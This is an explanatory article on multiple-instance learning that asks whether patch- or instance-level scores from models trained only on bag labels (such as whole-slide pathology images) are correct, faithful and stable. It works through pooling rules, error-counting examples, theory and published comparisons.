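# Whether instance scores can be trusted when a model is trained only on bag labels

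## Bags, instances and what a trustworthy instance score would be

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) is a form of machine learning in which the training examples come in groups, called bags, and each bag has a single label. The items in a bag are called instances. The standard example comes from pathology. To see whether a breast cancer has spread, a pathologist examines a thin stained slice of lymph node on a glass slide, which a scanner turns into an image of some ten billion pixels. A neural network cannot process an image that large in one piece, so software cuts it into small square patches. The slide is the bag, and each patch is an instance. The slide is labelled "tumour" or "no tumour", usually from the pathology report, but the patches are unlabelled. The model has to learn to predict the slide's label from these patches.

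Models are trained this way mostly because labelling instances takes so much work. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes CAMELYON, a public collection of such slides. All 1,399 have a slide label, but only 209 come with hand-drawn outlines of the metastases, the deposits of cancer that has spread. For the first part of the collection, CAMELYON16, a lab technician and a PhD student traced the outlines, and one of two breast pathologists then checked each outline. *BagShift* (2026) counts between 112 and 23,759 patches per CAMELYON16 slide, with a median of 5,137. Even in a slide with cancer, few patches may contain any. *Contrastive Cross-Bag Augmentation for Multiple Instance Learning-based Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) reports that 23 of the 48 tumour slides in the test set have tumour in fewer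 than 1% of their patches.

A doctor told that a slide contains a tumour will want to know where it is. Showing this requires a score for each patch, usually drawn over the slide as a coloured heatmap. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers also use these maps to check that a model relies on tissue rather than staining differences or scanning artefacts, and to discover tissue patterns not previously linked to a disease or its outcome. The same model classifies slides and scores patches, but it is trained only on slide labels. Classifying slides well does not by itself show that its patch scores can be trusted.

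### Three rules for a bag label

Write a bag as B = {x₁, …, xₙ} and suppose that each instance x has a label y(x) of its own, 0 or 1, hidden during training. Something has to connect the hidden labels to the visible one. Cheplygina, Tax and Loog (2014), in *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets*, point out that without an assumption about this link, nobody can get instance labels out of bag labels at all. The usual assumption in MIL is the any-positive rule:

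y(B) = max{y(x₁), …, y(xₙ)}

A bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is positive. An instance that makes its bag positive is called a key instance. This rule suits tumour slides and one of the oldest MIL problems, predicting whether a molecule will work as a drug. A molecule can fold into many shapes and is active if at least one of them is active, but chemists can observe only whether the molecule as a whole is active.

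If a bag is negative, every instance in it must be negative, since a single positive would have made the bag positive. But from a positive bag we learn only that at least one instance is positive, not which. For example, four patches have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of hidden labels. Only one is consistent with the bag label "no tumour", and the other 15 are consistent with "tumour". For a slide with 5,000 patches, the number of combinations consistent with "tumour" has about 1,500 digits.

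A model can learn about instances from bag labels because similar instances turn up in many bags. Fat and healthy lymph tissue appear in negative slides as well as positive ones, so a model that scored fat as tumour would get the negative slides wrong. Tumour cells appear only in positive slides. Training is in effect a process of elimination, but it can't rule out other things that also occur only in positive slides.

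Some tasks do not fit the any-positive rule. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of a beach photograph, which needs patches of both sand and water, and a traffic jam, which needs more than one car.

In learning from label proportions (LLP), the bag label is the share of positive instances. For example, a mail provider may have a fair estimate of how much of a user's mail is spam without knowing which messages are, or a statistics office may publish the share of a district's residents with some trait while keeping individual records private. With more than two classes, the label is a list of shares, one per class, as *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints* (2026) defines it. The aim is still to train a classifier for single instances. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (2026)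 describes a common training method that averages the model's instance predictions over the bag and pushes that average towards the known share.

Under the sum rule, each instance has a hidden value that can be any real number, not just 0 or 1, and the bag label is the total of these values. Reinforcement learning uses the same rule, adding up an agent's rewards over a run to get the return.

| Rule | Bag label | Hidden labellings that remain possible for a bag of four |
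|---|---|---|
| Any-positive | maximum of the y(x) | 1 if the bag is negative, 15 if it is positive |
| Proportion (LLP) | mean of the y(x) | 1 at 0% or 100%, 4 at 25% or 75%, 6 at 50% |
| Sum (return) | total of the y(x) | infinitely many |

Cheplygina, Tax and Loog argue that an exact share is a stronger constraint than "more than none" and should make learning easier. The counts for the four-instance bag support this. By the same count, the sum rule leaves infinitely many possibilities, since any three of the four numbers can take any value if the fourth makes up the difference. There too, only regularities across bags can narrow the possibilities.

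### Where an instance score comes from

An instance score is any number that a model trained on bag labels assigns to one instance. These scores come from three sources, and their meaning depends on the source.

Some models make a prediction for every instance and then combine the predictions into one for the bag. This is called pooling, and the simplest version takes the maximum. These models therefore compute instance scores on the way to the bag prediction, and each score looks like what the user wants, the probability that a given patch is tumour.

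Other models classify the slide without classifying individual patches. They turn each patch into a list of numbers, its features, then merge the features of all patches into a single description of the slide and classify that. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) proposed merging the features with a weighted average, using weights that the network learns and that sum to one over the bag, called attention weights. Ideally, the key instances of a positive bag would receive the large weights. The paper suggested interpreting the weights this way, but called them a "proxy" for an instance-level score.

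The remaining source is an attribution, a score that a separate procedure computes after training. The simplest procedure runs the trained model on each patch alone, as a bag of one, and records the prediction. Another distributes the bag prediction backwards through the network's layers, giving each patch a positive or negative share. Attributions can be computed for almost any model, including one that already has attention weights, so a single slide may have several heatmaps that disagree.

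### Correct, faithful, stable

People who call an instance score trustworthy may mean that it is correct, faithful or stable. A score is correct if it agrees with the hidden instance label. It is faithful if it reflects what the model used for its bag prediction, whether or not the model is right. It is stable if it changes little when the model is retrained on slightly different data.

Correctness and faithfulness come apart easily. Suppose a laboratory has the habit of marking tumour slides with green ink before scanning them, and a model with maximum pooling has learned to detect the ink. Here is an invented slide of four patches:

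| Patch | Hidden label | Instance score |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissue with green ink | 0 | 0.97 |
| Tumour | 1 | 0.04 |
| Fat | 0 | 0.03 |
| Healthy lymph tissue | 0 | 0.02 |

The model correctly predicts that the slide contains tumour, with a bag prediction of 0.97. Removing the inked patch lowers the prediction to 0.04, while removing the tumour patch leaves it unchanged. The instance scores are therefore faithful to how the model reached its answer, but they are wrong about both the inked patch and the tumour patch. The ink is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the bag label in training but breaks the rule by which instances are supposed to determine it. If someone painted the tumour patch red on the heatmap by hand without changing the model, the heatmap would be correct about that patch but no longer faithful to the model.

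The second error can arise from the structure of the image or the way software prepared it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that either can make a heatmap cover a lesion even though the model drew its evidence from elsewhere. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) concluded that tests of faithfulness should not use human-made labels. Wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and a test that rewards agreement with the labels will penalize a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction for pathology in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They use "causal validity" for whether disturbing a region changes the prediction and "causability" for whether the explanation fits what pathologists know, and they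 want both before a clinic relies on a heatmap.

Faithfulness concerns the model rather than the tissue, so testing it requires no patch labels. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues rank a slide's patches by score, remove them in a hundred steps from the highest down, and record the model's output at each step. They then repeat the process from the lowest up. If the scores are faithful, the output changes quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, and the area between the two curves measures how faithful they are. They argue that removal is a fairer test here than in most image recognition because a MIL model accepts bags of any size, and a slide with some patches missing is still an ordinary input.

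*Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) reports a shorter version of this test on CAMELYON16. Removing the top-scoring 10% of patches lowered the model's slide AUC, a measure of how well it separates tumour slides from healthy ones, from 0.973 to 0.835. Removing a random 10% lowered it only to 0.961. The top-scoring patches therefore include some that the predictions depend on, but not all of them, because keeping only the top 10% gave an AUC of 0.903. A model that had learned to detect green ink could produce the same pattern, so these results don't show that the high-scoring patches contain tumour.

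Stability can also be measured without instance labels. In *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning*, Cheplygina, Sørensen and colleagues (2017) trained one type of classifier ten times on lung scans, each time on a random 80% of the training patients, and compared the results on new scans. Each bag was a scan divided into fifty regions, labelled by whether the patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One diseased patient's scan was classified as positive all ten times, but several of its regions with visible emphysema, a form of lung damage, were positive in some runs and negative in others. One damaged region was negative in all ten runs, so its score was perfectly stable but apparently wrong.

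How unstable instance labels appear depends on how agreement is measured. Suppose two classifiers each mark 10 of 50 regions as positive, and 5 of those regions are the same. The classifiers agree on 40 regions, or 80%, but on 35 of those they agree that the tissue is healthy. They agree on only a third of the 15 regions that at least one of them marked positive. Cheplygina, Sørensen and colleagues report both measures and consider that the stricter one may matter more in diagnosis.

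Correctness is hard to define for some tasks because the hidden instance label may not exist. In predicting how long a patient will survive, for example, a strong immune response is evidence for a longer life and an aggressive growth pattern is evidence for a shorter one, and no single patch is "positive". For such tasks, *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) replaces instance labels with evidence scores. An instance's evidence score is a signed number for its effect on the bag label in the context of the other instances. Ordinary 0/1 labels satisfy this definition under the any-positive rule, so they are a special case of evidence scores.

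### Scoring the two levels

Bag accuracy is the share of bags that a model classifies correctly at a fixed cut-off, such as 0.5. Bag AUC (area under the curve), which needs no cut-off, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive bag a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues obtained bag AUCs between 0.97 and 1.00 for finding tumour on CAMELYON16, and between 0.62 and 0.71 for the much harder task of predicting a TP53 gene mutation from lung cancer slides.

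Instance AUC is the same measure applied to instances, the probability that a random positive instance scores above a random negative one. In the green-ink slide, the tumour patch scores above the fat and the lymph tissue but below the ink, so two of the three comparisons are correct and the instance AUC is 0.67. Accuracy would be a poor substitute on real slides where tumour covers under 1% of the patches, because a model that labels every patch healthy is more than 99% accurate but has an instance AUC of 0.5. *Dual-stream attention-guided learning for weakly supervised whole slide image classification* (2025) compares nine bag-trained models on synthetic bags with 10% positive patches and reports instance AUCs from 0.74 to 0.90.

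An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for attention weights and attributions as well as probabilities. But attention weights can be misleading when patches from several slides are ranked together, because the weights sum to one over each slide. A weight of 0.001 is well below average on a slide with 112 patches and more than twenty times the average on one with 23,759. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness* reduces this problem by rescaling the scores within each slide before comparing them.

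The threshold for calling a patch positive also varies. That same paper requires tumour over at least 1% of the patch's area, whereas *BagShift* accepts any overlap with a tumour outline. Many collections have no such outlines, so neither rule can be applied to them. *Denoising Mutual Knowledge Distillation in Bi-Directional Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) gives bag and instance results for CAMELYON16 but only bag results for TCGA-NSCLC, a set of lung cancer slides without patch labels.

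### Episodes as bags

The same ideas apply beyond images. In reinforcement learning, an episode (one complete run of an agent through its task) is a bag, each step is an instance, and the outcome of the run is the bag label. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) sets out this correspondence, with the return as the visible label and the rewards for single steps, which sum to the return, hidden during training. A step reward that a model infers from returns is therefore an instance score, and it can be correct, faithful or stable, or fail to be, like the score of an image patch. Language models that solve problems in writing fit the same scheme with a different label rule. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole chain of reasoning as the bag and its prefixes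 as the instances, where each prefix is the chain cut off after a given step. A prefix is positive if it contains an error, and the chain is positive exactly when at least one prefix is, which is the any-positive rule again. The label used in training is whether the final answer is wrong.

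## Why a model can be right about bags and wrong about instances

Under the any-positive rule, a model classifies a positive bag correctly even if it finds just one of the positive instances and misses the rest. It can also be correct by luck, if it misses all of them but labels a negative instance in the same bag as positive. Neither mistake changes the bag prediction, so training on bag labels does not correct them. In a negative bag, however, a single false positive makes the bag prediction wrong.

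### Counting the errors that bags hide

Suppose a model labels each instance positive or negative, and labels a bag positive if it labels at least one instance in it positive. Consider a bag with 10 positive instances, where the model detects each one independently with probability 0.2 and never labels a negative instance positive. It misses all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The model therefore labels the bag correctly about 89% of the time, while missing 80% of the positive instances on average.

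Two numbers describe the model's instance errors. The recall r is the share of positive instances that it finds, and the false-positive rate f is the share of negative instances that it wrongly calls positive. If a share q of the bags is positive, each positive bag holds p positive and n negative instances, and each negative bag holds m instances, then

bag error = q(1 − r)ᵖ(1 − f)ⁿ + (1 − q)[1 − (1 − f)ᵐ]

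The part after q is the chance that the model calls every instance in a positive bag negative. The part after (1 − q) is the chance of at least one false alarm in a negative bag. Vanwinckelen derives the same relationship in terms of accuracy in *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference* (2017), assuming that errors on different instances are independent.

| Contents of the bag | Recall | False-positive rate | Chance that the bag prediction is correct |
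|---|---|---|---|
| 1 positive, any number of negatives | 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| 10 positives, any number of negatives | 0.2 | 0 | 89% |
| 50 positives, any number of negatives | 0.2 | 0 | 99.999% |
| 1 positive, 99 negatives | 0 | 0.01 | 63% |
| 100 negatives | – | 0.01 | 37% |

The more positive instances a bag contains, the more of them a model can miss and still label the bag correctly. In the fourth row, the model never finds a positive instance, yet it labels about 63% of positive bags correctly because of false positives. With the same false-positive rate, it labels 99% of the instances in negative bags correctly but only 37% of the bags.

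The 37% depends on the false alarms falling at random. Carbonneau and colleagues consider the case where every negative bag of 100 instances contains exactly one false alarm, so the model gets 99% of the instances right but none of the negative bags. If the false alarms instead filled one negative bag in every hundred and left the others clean, the model would get 99% of both the instances and the negative bags right.

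Training on bag labels therefore favours models that raise few false alarms and find only the most obvious positives. On a slide where tumour covers thousands of patches, such a model could mark a handful and leave the rest blank on the heatmap without lowering its slide accuracy.

Using scores instead of yes-or-no labels doesn't remove the problem. Suppose every positive bag has ten positive instances, one scoring 0.9 and the other nine 0.01, and every negative instance scores 0.1. With maximum pooling, every positive bag scores 0.9 and every negative bag 0.1, so the bag AUC is a perfect 1. But nine out of ten positive instances score below every negative one, so the instance AUC is 0.1, far worse than chance.

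Which of two models is better can even depend on how instances are grouped. In an example from Vanwinckelen, one in seven instances and half the bags are positive. Model A correctly identifies 90% of the positive instances but mislabels 80% of the negative ones as positive. Model B identifies only 20% of the positive instances and mislabels 30% of the negative ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
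| Instance accuracy | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Bag accuracy if positive bags hold 1 positive and 1 negative, and negative bags hold 5 instances | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Bag accuracy if positive bags hold 1 positive and 5 negatives, and negative bags hold 1 instance | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Model B is better on instances throughout. Regrouping the same instances is enough to move it from worst to best on bags.

### Errors that cancel out in a proportion

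Instance errors can also cancel in learning from label proportions (LLP), where the bag label is the share of positives. If every training bag is 30% positive, a model can predict 0.3 for every instance. The average prediction matches the share in every bag, so the loss is zero, but all instances have the same score, so the instance AUC is 0.5. A model that gives yes-or-no labels can do even worse. In a bag of ten with three positives, it could label three negatives as positive and all three positives as negative, which gives the correct share with six wrong labels.

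Variation between bags rules out the constant prediction. If the bags' shares of positives differ, the best constant is their average, and its mean squared error on the bags equals the variance of the shares. Bags of 1,000 instances drawn at random from a population that is 30% positive have shares that typically differ from 30% by about 1.4 percentage points, so the constant has a squared error of only 0.0002. For random bags of ten, the typical difference is 14 points and the error is 0.02, a hundred times larger. Large bags are more useful if they differ systematically, as rich and poor districts do.

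Different shares rule out the constant, but other wrong answers may survive. Suppose that emails come in two kinds, with and without links, and that each kind has its own spam rate, the same for all users. Half of one user's emails have links, and 30% of that user's mail is spam. For another user, 80% have links and 45% is spam. Writing a for the spam rate among emails with links and b for the rate among the others gives two equations:

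0.5a + 0.5b = 0.30
0.8a + 0.2b = 0.45

The only solution is a = 0.55 and b = 0.05. If exactly half of every user's emails had links, the left-hand side would be the same for everyone, and we couldn't separate a from b however many users we had. With more kinds of email, there must be at least as many users as kinds, and their mixtures must differ enough that no equation follows from the others.

In practice, often no available classifier labels every instance correctly. *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* (2024) gives an example of this where minimizing the error on proportions guarantees nothing about performance on instances.

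### Innocent instances that occur only beside positives

The errors so far come from a model that uses bag labels poorly or has too little variation to learn from. Sometimes, though, the labels cannot distinguish right from wrong instance scores. Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, give the example of learning to recognize a spoon from photographs labelled only by whether they contain one. Suppose every photograph shows either both a spoon and a fork or neither. A model that detects forks will then label every photograph correctly, just as a model that detects spoons will. More photographs of the same kind won't help, since both models will also be right about those.

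The green ink in the earlier slide example is a fork in this sense if the laboratory marks every tumour slide and no healthy one. The problem also arises under rules other than the any-positive rule. When an episode's return is the sum of its step rewards and two steps always occur together, the returns can determine only their combined reward.

Such companions can even help a model predict bags. Carbonneau and colleagues note that some bird species are often heard together, so the song of one helps to predict whether a recording contains the other. But the same association produces false alarms when the model scores instances. Carbonneau and colleagues also question whether models that do well on Fox, a set of animal photographs that researchers often used to compare MIL methods, detect foxes or the forest behind them. The image segments have no labels to check this against. The best models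 were right about 70% of the time, which Carbonneau and colleagues consider plausible for a forest detector if many of the other animals live in deserts or under the sea.

A photograph of a fork without a spoon would show the learner that forks are negative instances. Doran and Ray generalize this by requiring that whenever a negative instance of any kind appears, its bag has at least a minimum probability, γ, of being negative. Each kind then appears in negative bags often enough for a learner to recognize it as negative.

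How often forks appear without spoons matters in practice. Suppose 1,000 photographs show a fork and 990 of them also show a spoon, so γ is 0.01 for forks, and suppose spoons never appear without forks. If the task is to predict which photographs contain a spoon, a perfect fork detector makes 10 mistakes on these photographs. A spoon detector that misses 3% of the spoon photographs makes about 30. Choosing by bag accuracy would favor the fork detector, even though the ten photographs without a spoon are evidence that it detects the wrong object.

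Large bags can make γ very small even if no two kinds of instance tend to occur together. If bags are random samples, a negative instance is in a negative bag only when all the other instances in the bag are negative. If 90% of the population is negative, the probability of this is 0.9⁹, or 39%, for a bag of 10, and 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.003%, for a bag of 100. Almost every bag of 100 is therefore positive, and all the evidence about what is harmless has to come from the few negative ones.

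### When good bag predictions do carry over

Success on bags guarantees success on instances in one case. Vanwinckelen points out that a model right about every possible bag must also be right about every instance, because a single instance can be a bag of its own, with the same label. But the possible bags include some that may never occur in the data. A model can label every photograph in a collection correctly and still mislabel a fork cropped out of one.

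Doran and Ray prove a more useful guarantee. If γ is above zero, a learner with enough data can find an instance classifier with as low an error as desired. The procedure copies each bag's label to its instances. Among the classifiers that label every instance from a negative bag negative, it chooses the one that labels the most instances from positive bags positive. The copied negative labels are all correct, so only the positive ones may be wrong. The amount of data the proof requires grows at least in proportion to 1/γ, so if harmless instances appear in negative bags a tenth as often, the proof requires at least ten times as many examples.

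This guarantee assumes that at least one of the classifiers under consideration labels every instance correctly, which the imperfect spoon detector does not. It also applies only to this procedure, which can be computationally intractable, and not to the usual practice of minimizing errors on bags. Doran and Ray write that it is "not clear" whether a model trained in the usual way will label instances successfully.

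Ranking instances is easier than labelling them. The probability that a bag is positive, given that it contains a particular instance, is 1 for a positive instance and at most 1 − γ for a negative one. A model that estimated this probability accurately would rank every positive instance above every negative one, giving an instance AUC of 1. Doran and Ray prove that ordinary supervised learning with copied bag labels can achieve a high instance AUC in this way. Turning the ranking into labels requires a cut-off between 1 − γ and 1, and γ is usually unknown.

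They also prove a guarantee in the opposite direction, that the bag error is at most the instance error multiplied by the number of instances in the largest bag. This limit is useful for small bags. But for slides of 5,000 patches, an instance error of one in 5,000 allows a bag error of 100%, so a model can also be good at instances and bad at bags.

For LLP, *On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014) proves that under mild conditions, a classifier with a low error on proportions also has a low error on instances. Nearly pure bags, in which almost all instances have the same label, show how this can happen. Suppose that 5% of a bag is positive and that a model giving yes-or-no labels predicts exactly 5%. It can miss at most the 5% that are positive. Since its total is right, it must have as many false alarms as misses, so at most 10% of its labels are wrong. In general, for a bag with a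 share s of positives,

instance error ≤ error in the predicted share + 2 × min(s, 1 − s)

In a bag whose instances all have the same label, the error in the predicted share of positives equals the error rate on instances. In a bag that is half positive, a model can predict the correct share and still mislabel every instance. The training data also need both nearly all-positive and nearly all-negative bags. If every bag is 5% positive, a model that labels everything negative is 95% accurate on instances but has not learned to tell positives from negatives.

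### What older experiments found

Three comparisons from the 2010s tested how well bag-level and instance-level performance agree. They are now mainly of historical interest because they used methods such as support vector machines, nearest neighbours and decision trees, rather than the neural networks that score pathology slides today. But they covered many datasets with known instance labels, which are rare in MIL.

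Vanwinckelen ran fourteen MIL methods on three groups of datasets, in work also published as the journal article *Instance-level accuracy versus bag-level accuracy in multi-instance learning*. The first group came from SIVAL, a collection of photographs of 25 household objects, with each photograph cut into 31 or 32 segments. The second consisted of artificial bags of about 40 posts from internet newsgroups, where a positive bag contained posts on a chosen topic. The third consisted of ordinary classification problems, such as spam detection, with the instances grouped into bags of two to ten.

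The study measured how often the better of two methods on bags was also the better one on instances. If the two levels were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. When methods were compared by AUC, it was clearly higher on the newsgroup datasets, with 95% confidence intervals ranging from 56–75% on the worst dataset to 82–95% on the best. It was also above 50% on every dataset of small artificial bags. But of the 24 photograph datasets listed, only three had an interval entirely above 50%, and six had one entirely below it. On those six, the better method on bags was usually the worse one on instances.

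In one of these six, the task was to find a bottle of Ajax Orange dish liquid. The method with the highest bag AUC, 0.97, had an instance AUC of 0.57, barely better than chance. The method with the highest instance AUC, 0.83, had a bag AUC of 0.31. Vanwinckelen looked at individual predictions and found that methods built on the any-positive rule almost always labelled negative segments correctly but often missed positive ones. These methods could pick out the most obvious positive segment in a photograph without finding the others.

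The number of positive instances per bag may explain why the photographs were so different from the newsgroups. A positive photograph had about eight positive segments on average, so a model could miss seven and still be right about the bag. A positive newsgroup bag usually had only one or two positive posts, so a model that found one had usually found at least half of them.

Carbonneau and colleagues saw a similar effect when they controlled the number of positives directly. They made bags of 20 letters and counted three of the alphabet's 26 letters as positive. They then gradually raised the share of positives in the positive bags. Some methods designed to classify bags got better at classifying bags but not instances. Once such a method recognizes one of the three letters in a bag, it can ignore the other two.

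Doran and Ray compared five support vector machine methods on 45 datasets with instance labels. The method with the highest bag AUC also had the highest instance AUC on 13 of them, compared with the nine expected from choosing at random. Their results for one dataset of bird recordings show how little bag performance can reveal:

| Method | Bag AUC | Instance AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MI-SVM | 0.928 | 0.570 |
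| Copied bag labels | 0.931 | 0.782 |
| MICA | 0.919 | 0.814 |
| mi-SVM | 0.934 | 0.857 |

Bag labels alone would have given almost no reason to prefer one of these methods to another. MI-SVM represents each positive bag by its single most positive instance, while the similarly named mi-SVM trains on all instances and repeatedly revises their labels. The reverse failure also occurred on one newsgroup dataset, where mi-SVM had an instance AUC of 0.906 but a bag AUC of only 0.538.

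The "copied bag labels" method is an ordinary support vector machine trained as if every instance had the label of its bag, so many of its positive training labels are wrong. Yet it had the best average rank for instance AUC across the 45 datasets. Carbonneau and colleagues found much the same on 58 problems involving photographs, bird recordings and newsgroups. The best methods for labelling instances were mi-SVM and the plain support vector machine with copied labels, which both did better than several methods designed for MIL and trained to classify bags correctly.

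## How the pooling rule decides what an instance score means

MI-SVM and mi-SVM performed similarly on bags of bird recordings but very differently on instances. MI-SVM learns from one instance in each positive bag, while mi-SVM learns from all of them. In a neural network, the pooling rule similarly determines which instances the network learns from, as well as whether it makes predictions for single instances at all.

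### One slide under six pooling rules

A network turns instance i into a list of features hᵢ, called its embedding. A classifier g turns these features into a log-odds score, which is positive for "tumour" and negative for "healthy", and σ converts the log-odds into a probability. The predicted probability of tumour for instance i alone is therefore pᵢ = σ(g(hᵢ)), and aᵢ is the instance's attention weight, if the model has one.

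| Pooling rule | Bag prediction | Instance score |
|---|---|---|
| Max | max pᵢ | pᵢ |
| Mean of instance predictions | (1/n) Σ pᵢ | pᵢ |
| Mean of embeddings | σ(g((1/n) Σ hᵢ)) | none |
| Attention | σ(g(Σ aᵢhᵢ)) | aᵢ |
| Additive | σ(Σ g(aᵢhᵢ)) | g(aᵢhᵢ) |
| Conjunctive | σ(Σ aᵢg(hᵢ)) | aᵢg(hᵢ) |

*Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "conjunctive" pooling. It treats a time series as a bag and each time point as an instance. A time point gets a high score only if both its attention weight and its own prediction are high. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, but the weights don't have to sum to 1. The sum of the weighted predictions is divided by the number of time points.

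In a small example, a slide has three patches, and a single feature h measures how much each patch looks like tumour. The feature is 3 for the tumour patch, 1 for the patch of inflamed but healthy tissue and −1 for the fat patch. The classifier uses the feature as the log-odds, so g(h) = h. The attention weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, in the same order.

| Pooling rule | Tumour | Inflamed tissue | Fat | Bag prediction |
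|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Mean of instance predictions | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Mean of embeddings | – | – | – | 0.73 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Additive or conjunctive | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0.80 |

The attention weights rank the inflamed tissue first, although the classifier scores the tumour patch much higher. Fat also has a positive weight, even though it is evidence against a tumour. *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) points out that attention heatmaps in pathology do not show whether a patch counts for or against the prediction or, with several classes, which class it supports.

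The last two rows have the same bag prediction because the classifier in the example is linear. If g is linear and the weights sum to one, then g(Σ aᵢhᵢ) = Σ aᵢg(hᵢ), so attention pooling and conjunctive pooling are the same model. Additive pooling differs only in how many times it adds the classifier's constant term, which is zero in this example. Baručić and Kybic (2025), in *Multiple Instance Learning: Attention to Instance Classification*, use a single linear layer for g and describe this as a common choice. For such a model, an attention heatmap and a conjunctive heatmap display the same computation in two ways. The pooling rules differ in substance only when g has more layers.

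### Which instances the network learns from

The example keeps the network fixed, so max pooling and mean pooling produce the same instance scores. Training with each pooling rule would make them differ. In *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) worked out these differences by calculating how the bag loss responds to a small change in each instance prediction.

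With max pooling, a training step uses only the highest-scoring instance in a bag, so if a slide has fifty tumour patches, it uses one of them and the others can go undetected. Jia and colleagues add that relying on one instance can make training unstable. The restriction is looser in networks that mix information between neighbouring instances. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) points out that in these networks, a training signal at one moment of a recording can reach the moments around it.

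When the bag score is the mean of the instance predictions, every instance has the same influence on it, 1/n. This is right for a negative bag, where all predictions should fall, but in a positive bag training raises the predictions for fat and inflamed tissue along with tumour. Mean pooling therefore resembles copying the bag label to every instance, which ranked instances surprisingly well in the older experiments. Taking the mean of embeddings also treats all patches alike, and adjusts every patch's features in the same direction.

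Under the three rules with attention, an instance's influence grows with its weight, but training changes the weights too. Wang and colleagues analysed a weighted average of instance predictions, which is a form of conjunctive pooling. Training shifts weight towards instances with predictions above the bag's in a positive bag, as one would hope, but towards instances with low predictions in a negative bag. Suppose a healthy slide has three patches with predictions of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and weights of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. The bag prediction is only 0.12, so training does little to correct the false alarm of 0.9, and the patch's tiny weight reduces the correction further. Multiplying each prediction by its weight would hide this false alarm on a heatmap, but the instance classifier would still be wrong.

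Wang and colleagues tested the analysis on ten-second audio clips labelled only with the vehicle and warning sounds they contained. For the test clips, the labels also gave the times of each sound, so they could check the predictions second by second. Precision is the share of detections that are right, and F1 combines precision with recall.

| Pooling of instance predictions | F1 for whole clips | Precision for one-second segments | Recall for one-second segments |
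|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Mean | 50% | 36% | 49% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 49% | 37% | 44% |

Max pooling missed most of the segments, and the other two rules raised many false alarms, as expected from their gradients. Wang and colleagues preferred to weight each prediction by its own value, which balanced misses and false alarms better, with 46% precision and 42% recall.

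### What a model gains by pooling features first

Ilse and colleagues call the mean "definitely a bad" way to pool instance scores but think it can work for pooling features. In the beach example, each patch could have two features, one for sand and one for water. A photograph with one patch each of sand, water and sky would then have average features of ⅓ and ⅓, and a classifier can learn to label a photograph "beach" when both averages are well above zero.

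An average of instance predictions is never larger than the largest prediction. If a beach photograph is scored this way, at least one photograph made up entirely of sand, entirely of water or entirely of sky would score at least as high. Max pooling has the same limitation.

This freedom often improves bag accuracy, but the classifier no longer scores individual instances as part of its prediction. The beach classifier doesn't identify which patch is the beach, and that question has no right answer. Even when there is a right answer for each patch, as with tumour, the classifier was trained on averages of thousands of patches. Someone can still run it on one patch, treated as a bag of one, but that patch may look unlike any average in the training data.

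### Jang and Kwon's condition for learning about instances

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, tried to prove which pooling rules can be trusted at the instance level. They use the standard definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learnability, under which an algorithm can learn a task if, for every possible data distribution, enough data make its error almost certainly close to the lowest error that any model of its type could achieve. They assume that an algorithm can learn to classify bags and ask when it can also learn to classify instances.

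Their condition is that the lowest achievable bag risk (expected error) must equal a weighted sum of the lowest achievable instance risks, with weights that sum to one. If the instances in a bag are statistically independent, an unweighted sum is enough. They also require that the prediction for each instance depend only on that instance.

Jang and Kwon conclude from this that pooling instance predictions without weights works only for independent instances, because it cannot represent relationships between them. Embedding pooling fails because it never forms a prediction from a single instance. Attention and additive pooling fail because, before classifying an instance's features, they multiply them by a weight that depends on the whole bag. Conjunctive pooling classifies first and applies the weight afterwards, so it passes in general. Jang and Kwon find support in synthetic tests by Raff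 and Holt, in which mi-Net, a network that pools instance predictions, followed the any-positive rule and its embedding counterpart, MI-Net, did not.

Their own experiments used bags of ten handwritten digits. A bag belongs to class 1 if it contains both a 3 and a 5, to class 2 if it contains a 1 but no 7, to class 3 if it contains a 1 and a 7, and otherwise to class 0. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results.

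| Model | Pooling | Bag AUC | Instance AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL | attention | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Loss-Attention | attention | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| SA-AbMILP | attention | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| TransMIL | attention | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Additive MIL | additive | 0.92 | 0.81 |
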